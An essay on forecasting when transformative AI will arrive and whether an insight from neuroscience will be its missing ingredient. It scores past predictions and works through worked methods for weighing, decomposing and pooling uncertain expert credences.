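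Vicarious had a similar plan and more money. Dileep George, who had co-founded Numenta, started it in 2010 with Scott Phoenix, and its investors eventually included Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. Phoenix described the goal as a computer that thinks like a person. In 2017 the company published a vision system in *Science* that borrowed several features of the visual cortex, such as separate treatment of outlines and surfaces. It solved two thirds of the distorted-text puzzles that websites then used to keep out bots, and needed several hundred times less training data than a comparable deep network. Ideas from the cortex had improved sample efficiency, as expected, but only on one narrow task, and the success didn't extend to others. Vicarious turned to factory robots, and in 2022 Alphabet bought it for about $100 million, less than its investors had put in.

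The predictions of DeepMind's founders are the hardest to score. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met at a computational neuroscience unit in London and founded the company with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. In a talk that year, Hassabis argued that researchers should take algorithms from what neuroscientists know about whole brain systems, such as the hippocampus, rather than ignore the brain or copy its every detail. He has since said that the founders expected the project to take about twenty years. Legg wrote on his blog at the end of 2009 that human-level AGI was most likely around 2025, with an average date of 2028 and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036.

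Those dates look far better now than they did then. As of December 2026, the most likely year has passed without AGI, but the average is still two years away, and most informed people would find it arguable. The predicted method has held up less well. DeepMind's great successes came mainly from deep networks, reinforcement learning and search, and its Gemini models are transformers. The clearest recent idea it took from neuroscience, the algorithm that protects important weights, did not solve the problem it addressed. Fast progress from any source makes an early date look good, so a forecaster can be roughly right about the date while being largely wrong about the method.

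### Dates from hardware

The same thing may be happening to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, which he estimated at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, by about 2019, and that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The hardware was late, since a $1,000 graphics card of 2019 did about 1.3 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second, roughly 1/1,500 of his figure. But in 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and a human judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet on the test with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor is still open because it requires two-hour interviews.

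In 2005 Kurzweil expected the software for human-level AI to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and thought that good models of all its regions would exist by the late 2020s. Nothing close to that exists even for a mouse. He may still win his bet because of language models, but they learned to talk from text, so he would not win for the reason he gave.

In 1988, Moravec forecast strong AI by about 2010. Supercomputers became as fast as he expected on schedule, but strong AI did not arrive. In 1998 he raised his estimate of the brain's speed to 10¹⁴ operations a second and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. They have, if one counts the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Both forecasts were about right on hardware, but he could not predict from hardware how long people would take to write the software. Cotra's biological anchors model is more elaborate but leaves the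 same gap.

### Scaling that was supposed to stall, or to arrive sooner

Forecasters who didn't rely on the brain have also been wrong. In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that it does. LeCun had assumed that nobody writes such things down, and he underestimated how much a network can infer from what people do write. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. GPT-4 appeared a year later. Marcus's complaint that language models make confident mistakes has held up much better than the claim in his title.

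A wider group of forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had argued that AI progress would be smooth and fairly predictable, said 8%, while Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard.

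The next step came even faster. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey estimated that AI was 27 years from solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the institute asked 277 experts a similar question in August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over the years, that is a chance of about 5% by 20 November 2026, when Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Whether AI solved the problem is debatable, since Alpöge guided Claude, but it clearly helped substantially.

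A forecast about software work missed in a similar way, though by less. The 2026 panel predicted the longest task AI could finish with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Eighteen days after it opened, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

Enthusiasts have made the opposite mistake and expected too much too soon, most often about jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of radiology places. Hinton has since conceded that he spoke too broadly, because he had been thinking about image analysis, which is only part of a radiologist's work. In 2024 Elon Musk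 predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, but by most definitions it wasn't.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then AI research in 2027. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group again moved its forecasts slightly earlier. These dates deserve wide margins of error because they moved later and then earlier within eighteen months.

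### How good experts are at this

In the best-known study of AI predictions, from 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of those 95 put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the pattern was similar across decades. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a tendency to say "in 25 years or so" no matter when the question is asked. Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years for brain-like AI fits this pattern well, which is a reason to be wary of it.

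Another of the study's findings, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, is cited even more often but is unreliable because it came from a spreadsheet mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced the result to this mistake in 2016, when she noticed that the public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The mistake does not affect the clustering of dates. But the clustering shows only that most of the predictions must be wrong, since they contradict one another, and does not show that today's predictions are wrong.

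The psychologist Philip Tetlock has much better data, but on politics and economics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he gathered tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than most of the experts. Specialists predicted events in their own field no better than well-informed people from other fields did. The better forecasters drew on many ideas and changed their minds more easily than the worst, who tended to explain everything through one big idea.

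Tetlock's finding applies in part to a researcher with a single grand theory of the cortex. But his experts were not building the things they forecast, and an AI researcher may know of results that outsiders haven't seen. There is reason for caution about generalists too, since superforecasters did worse than specialists on the mathematical olympiad, though both groups' estimates were far too low. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that researchers as a group have also tended to predict advances too late. It gives the example that in 2022 they thought AI was still years away from writing simple Python code.

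Over a single year, people do rather well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions of 421 people, mostly junior and mostly expecting human-level AI soon, with what happened:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
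| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests but off by nearly half on revenue, the only economic measure in the table, partly because the starting revenue figure was a few months old. Cotra came third, so a forecaster whose long-range date proved too late can still be excellent at short range. More important here, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Both groups could extend the same trends. They disagreed about how far those trends would carry over to work that no benchmark covers, and a year of benchmark scores did not settle that.

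### Patel changes his mind

Patel has publicly changed his forecasts more than once. In 2023 he gave scaling a 70% chance of leading to AGI by 2040. In June 2025, after trying to get useful office work out of language models, he called continual learning the main obstacle and gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. Earlier in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November 2026, a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

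Patel's revision is a good example of updating in some respects. He had said beforehand what he thought was missing, so readers can see exactly what he revised, and he responded to results rather than to the mood of the industry. But AI got good at mathematics without learning on the job, in a field where a computer can check the answer, so its success there doesn't remove the obstacle he had identified. His new date also depends on AI research being enough like mathematics for AI to master it soon, and on the resulting automated researchers finding a way around whatever else is missing. Training runs produce scores, which makes AI research more like mathematics than most work is, but a new learning algorithm is still much harder to check than a proof.

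Patel's update mostly weakens the claim that a discovery about the brain is the missing ingredient. If Patel is right, existing methods are less likely to fall short, and if they do fall short, automated researchers will probably speed up the search for what is missing more in machine learning than in neuroscience.

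## How to weigh a weakly held expert guess

Patel gives numbers and dates, but many views about what AI lacks come without them. Marblestone calls his idea about the brain's loss functions a "personal hunch". A researcher who says "I weakly believe that AI needs a discovery about the brain" could think the claim is unlikely, perhaps 15%, and have solid reasons for that figure. Or the researcher could think it 60% likely, but on so little evidence that an afternoon's reading might lower the figure to 30%.

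### Low credence and unstable credence

Vague forecasts can be misread. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, an adviser wrote that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. According to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, the adviser later said this meant 25%, but President Kennedy thought it meant better odds. A number would have prevented the misunderstanding, but Kennedy still would not have learned from it how much the adviser knew, or how easily new information would change the estimate.

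Forecasters call this second property resilience. A credence is resilient if new evidence is unlikely to change it much. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts/terms* adds that a change in credence should count only if it comes from a change in what the forecaster knows. For example, a 1% chance of a brain injury that would leave the forecaster convinced of the claim doesn't make today's credence less resilient.

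The estimate from AI's record of borrowing from neuroscience, for example, has low resilience. Two clear successes in eight advances gave a 30% chance that the next major idea will come from brain research. One more success would raise that to 4/11, or 36%. If the 30% had come from 299 successes in 998 advances, one more would leave it at 30%. It is better to say "30%, but another month's reading could take me anywhere from 10% to 50%" than "fairly unlikely", which hides the estimate without showing how weak its basis is.

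Byrnes made a similar distinction in an online exchange about how long a successor to LLMs would take to develop. Another writer had called it "extremely unlikely" that a new kind of AI would get from conception to AGI within seven years. Byrnes took this to mean less than 0.1%, which he called much too confident, even assuming that LLMs won't lead to AGI. He said he would have agreed with "<20%" closely enough not to reply. The writer answered that they had given no number for this step, but that Byrnes's reading was understandable because they had used the same phrase for the overall chance of AGI within seven years, which they put well below 0.1%.

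Both figures are low, but 0.1% requires much stronger evidence than 20%. The odds are 1 to 4 at 20% and 1 to 999 at 0.1%, so to move from the first to the second, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 250 times more probable if the claim is false than if it is true. Nobody has evidence that strong about an idea that is still unidentified.

Overconfidence is also a worse mistake than caution here. A common scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability they gave to what happened. If the unlikely event occurs, the penalty is 6.9 for someone who said 0.1% and 1.6 for someone who said 20%. If it doesn't occur, the penalties are 0.001 and 0.22. The 20% forecast has the lower average penalty whenever the true chance is above 4%.

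A credence of 0.1% can't be as tentative as one of 20%. A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone sees a one in ten chance that new evidence will raise their credence to 5%. That possibility alone contributes 0.5%, so their credence today can't be 0.1%. Anyone who admits to knowing little about how the next kind of AI will work should avoid numbers so close to zero.

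Byrnes's 20% is only the highest figure he would not have disputed, so quoting it as his own forecast would be misleading. It also concerns the time from an idea to AGI, not whether the idea will come from the brain.

### The claim in four steps

For a biological insight to be the missing ingredient, four things have to be true. Existing methods must fall short. The remedy must be an idea, because otherwise only a copied brain could lead to transformative AI. Brains must contain that idea in a form that researchers can extract and engineers can use. And neuroscientists must find it before anyone else does. The probability of the whole claim is the product of the four probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps are true. The numbers below are illustrations:

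| Step | Cautious | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods fall short | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| The remedy is an idea | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Brains contain it in usable form | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Neuroscience finds it first | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Product** | **0.056** | **0.28** |

A reasonable person could defend the estimates in either column. No single step differs by more than a factor of two, but the products differ by a factor of five. On a logarithmic scale, 43% of that gap comes from who finds the idea first, 35% from whether existing methods fall short, and only 7% from whether brains contain the idea.

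Much of the case for looking to the brain concerns that small part. Byrnes's existence-proof argument, for example, supports the view that existing methods fall short and that brains contain the remedy, but it is little evidence about who will find that remedy. In the cautious column, certainty that brains contain a usable idea would raise the result from 5.6% to 7%, while doubling the chance that neuroscience finds it first would raise the result to 11%.

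Multiplying the probabilities of the last three steps gives the chance that brain research supplies the remedy if existing methods fall short. It is 14% in the cautious column and 41% in the favourable one. The historical record suggested 10% to 30%, so the favourable figure depends on neuroscience doing better than it has so far.

### Why more steps can make a forecast worse

Breaking a claim into steps shows where people disagree, but it can also produce a misleadingly low probability. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage, which meant at most about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

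According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, the original 2% estimate for Trump may have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was thinking that after surviving four stages, he would still have only an even chance at each of the rest. Anyone who saw him get that far should have concluded that their picture of the race was wrong. The page quotes Yudkowsky, who calls this way of forecasting a "doomed methodology".

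Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is correct, and the errors come from the numbers people put in. They forget to revise the probability of each later step on the assumption that the earlier ones happened, and they avoid probabilities near 100%. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, but if the right figure for each step were 98%, the answer would be 82%.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies ten probabilities to get 0.4%. A critic objected that some of the steps are correlated, such as low running costs for AGI and a huge increase in chip and power production. The paper's authors agreed but said they had allowed for this. Their 46% for chips and power assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and would otherwise have been much lower. This is the right way to do the calculation, but ten steps still leave a lot of room for error. If every estimate is too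 low by a factor of 1.2, the product will be too low by a factor of about 2 after four steps and about 6 after ten. An appendix explains why there might be less confidence behind the 0.4% than it seems, which is an admission that the estimate has low resilience.

The four steps in the table need the same care. To estimate the chance that neuroscience finds the idea first, a forecaster has to assume that the richest companies, helped by AI agents, have tried to do without the idea and failed. A forecaster who had thought that failure unlikely should then suspect that machine-learning research is worse at finding such ideas than they had believed. Raising the last step from 0.25 to 0.35 to reflect this would bring the cautious product to 7.8%.

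Listing many possible routes causes the opposite error, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Suppose an enthusiast gives each of five theories of the cortex a 15% chance of containing the missing idea and adds them up to 75%. If the theories are independent, the chance that at least one contains it is only 56%. If each deserves 5%, that chance falls to 23%. Only one idea can be first, so the chances of being first can't add up to more than 100% across all proposals from neuroscience and machine learning.

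### Discounting for an expert's field

People who study brains for a living are likely to think that brains matter for AI, whether or not they do. Their endorsement is therefore weak evidence, and a likelihood ratio shows how weak. As an illustration, take a prior credence of 10% in the claim. Suppose a neuroscientist would endorse it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. After one endorsement the credence is

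0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.13

Now suppose the endorsement comes from someone less disposed to agree, such as an engineer who has spent a career on scaling. If the probability of endorsement is 0.4 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, the credence rises to 0.31. The engineer may know less about brains, but is much less likely to endorse the claim if it is false.

Counting experts can mislead even more. If ten neuroscientists endorse the claim and a forecaster treats their opinions as independent, the likelihood ratio of 1.33 is raised to the tenth power, giving 17.8, and the credence rises to 0.66. But the ten have read the same papers and chosen the same field for similar reasons. If they all rely on exactly the same evidence, their endorsements count as one, and the credence should stay at 0.13. For cases in between, a rule from survey statistics counts *n* opinions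 with a correlation of *ρ* between them as about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.5, ten opinions count as 1.8, which gives a credence of 0.16.

An expert who speaks against the interest of their own field deserves more attention. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter*, argues that many of the developments behind AI's success moved away from neuroscience, and that this will probably continue. Gershman judges the historical record similarly. On the invented figures above, a neuroscientist would reject the claim with probability 0.2 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, so one rejection cuts a credence of 10% to about 5%. In practice the effect should be smaller, since editors like surprising opinions and may publish them more often than neuroscientists hold them.

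Wishful thinking is unlikely to explain Byrnes's view, because he thinks finding the cortex's algorithm soon would be dangerous and hopes that nobody will. But although he trained as a physicist rather than a neuroscientist, he chose to study the brain's algorithms, presumably because he already thought them important. His endorsement should therefore count for little more than a neuroscientist's.

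The same discount applies to employees of AI companies who say that existing methods will be enough. They chose to work there, many own shares, and those who lose faith in scaling are more likely to leave. They see unreleased models and internal results, so their views deserve more weight on what those models can do than on whether existing methods will be enough. Founders who say that AI needs a new idea also have an interest, since their companies depend on that being true.

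Suppose a forecaster thinks existing methods have a 50% chance of falling short, and that brain research has a 20% chance of supplying the remedy if they do. The claim then has a probability of 10%. Suppose also that a company employee endorses scaling, and that the same probabilities apply, 0.8 for an endorsement if existing methods suffice and 0.6 if they fall short. This endorsement lowers the chance of a shortfall to 43% and the probability of the claim to 8.6%. Ten such endorsements, wrongly treated as independent, would lower it to about 1%. Wrongly assuming independence could therefore turn a credence of 10% into 66% or 1%, depending on which ten people the forecaster asked.

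Forecasters should also give an endorsement less weight once they have examined the arguments behind it. Someone who has worked through Byrnes's reasons and adjusted their credence has already used most of the information in his opinion.

### Pooling opinions that disagree

After these discounts, experts will still disagree, and a forecaster may want a single number. The simplest method is to average the probabilities. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. With two experts who give probabilities *p* and *q*, the pooled odds are

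√( *p*/(1 − *p*) × *q*/(1 − *q*) )

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give 1% and 10%. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 3.2%. The results differ more when one opinion is extreme. For the two figures in Byrnes's exchange, 0.1% and 20%, the average is 10% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%.

An advantage of the geometric method is that it gives the same result whether a forecaster pools the experts' opinions before or after they all update on the same new fact, as long as they agree on its likelihood ratio. It also did better than the average in two large tests on past forecasts. But a single overconfident expert can pull the result close to zero. The average is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the experts is correct but can't tell which. If there is an even chance that the expert who says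 20% is right, the probability is at least 10%, no matter how small the other expert's number is.

The arithmetic average suits the claim about the brain better than the geometric method does, because the experts hold incompatible theories of what AI lacks. Multiplying the steps together gives 5.6% with the cautious estimates and 28% with the favourable ones. The average of these two results is 17%, while the geometric method gives 13%. Averaging each step separately and then multiplying gives 14%, but this loses some information, because a person in the table who is optimistic about one step is also optimistic about the others.

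Neither formula sets the weights. Alexander describes choosing them informally in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, but prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly because he agrees with Lifland more often in conversation and partly because he can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of compute won't slow algorithmic progress. These are sensible reasons for giving an opinion less weight, but they make the result depend partly on who persuades Alexander in conversation.

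### One distribution of dates

The four scenarios imply different dates. To combine them, a forecaster multiplies each scenario's probability *w* by the chance *F* that transformative AI will have arrived by a given year in that scenario, and adds the results:

P(by year *y*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*y*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*y*) + *w*₃*F*₃(*y*) + *w*₄*F*₄(*y*)

Averaging the cautious and favourable columns gives weights of 45% for existing methods, 28% for a new idea from elsewhere and 17% for a biological insight. In the remaining 10%, existing methods fall short and no new idea makes up for it. The example below splits this 10% into 2% for a copied brain and 8% for transformative AI never arriving.

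The dates are also illustrations. The dates for a new idea use the nine-year version of Lindy's law from Astral Codex Ten, plus three years to build a working system. The dates for a biological insight allow five years for building, in case the insight doesn't suit existing chips.

| Scenario | Weight | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods suffice | 45% | 20% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
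| New idea from elsewhere | 28% | 10% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Biological insight | 17% | 0% | 31% | 50% | 68% |
| Copied brain | 2% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Never | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Combined** | **100%** | **12%** | **43%** | **60%** | **74%** |

The same search time can apply to neuroscience and machine learning, even though experiments on animals are slow. The scenario of a biological insight includes only cases where neuroscience makes the discovery first, which a slow field does only when its search happens to be quick. If the ratio between the two fields' chances of success in any one year stays constant, the date of the discovery doesn't depend on which field makes it.

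The combined median is 2037. Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Input changed | Chance by 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 2037 |
| Existing methods have a weight of 60%, or 30% | 48%, or 39% | 2036, or 2039 |
| Existing methods succeed five years earlier, or later | 52%, or 25% | 2035, or 2040 |
| Wait for an idea uses 2 years since the last advance, or 46 | 59%, or 32% | 2034, or 2045 |
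| No new ideas come from the brain, or all of them do | 45%, or 41% | 2037, or 2038 |

The median date depends most on the wait for a new idea, shifting by 11 years between the shortest and longest waits assumed. The 2-year figure counts from the reasoning models and the 46-year figure from the convolutional network, and no data settle which starting point is better. For the chance by 2035, the timing of success with existing methods matters about as much as the wait. The median shifts by only about a year between assuming that every new idea comes from brains and assuming that none does. A forecaster who cares only about the date can therefore spend much less effort on the dispute about neuroscience than on how long any new idea would take.

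Cotra's forecast was too confident because it treated uncertain inputs as if they were known. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research objected that her model used single values instead of ranges for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices. The model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the median date informed people now expect. The illustration above has the same fault, because each row uses one fixed set of dates.

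A published distribution can also be lopsided. Alexander gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. In the scenario he thinks most likely, this happens in 2031, three years before his median, because delays could be much longer than any speed-up. He keeps some probability for dates after 2045 partly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

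His dates are for when AI could do those jobs, and he expects a further wait before it does even half of them. He gives a 50% chance that this wait is less than ten years. In the illustration, adding a fixed ten-year wait would move the median from 2037 to 2047, nearly as much as the difference between the shortest and longest searches for a new idea.
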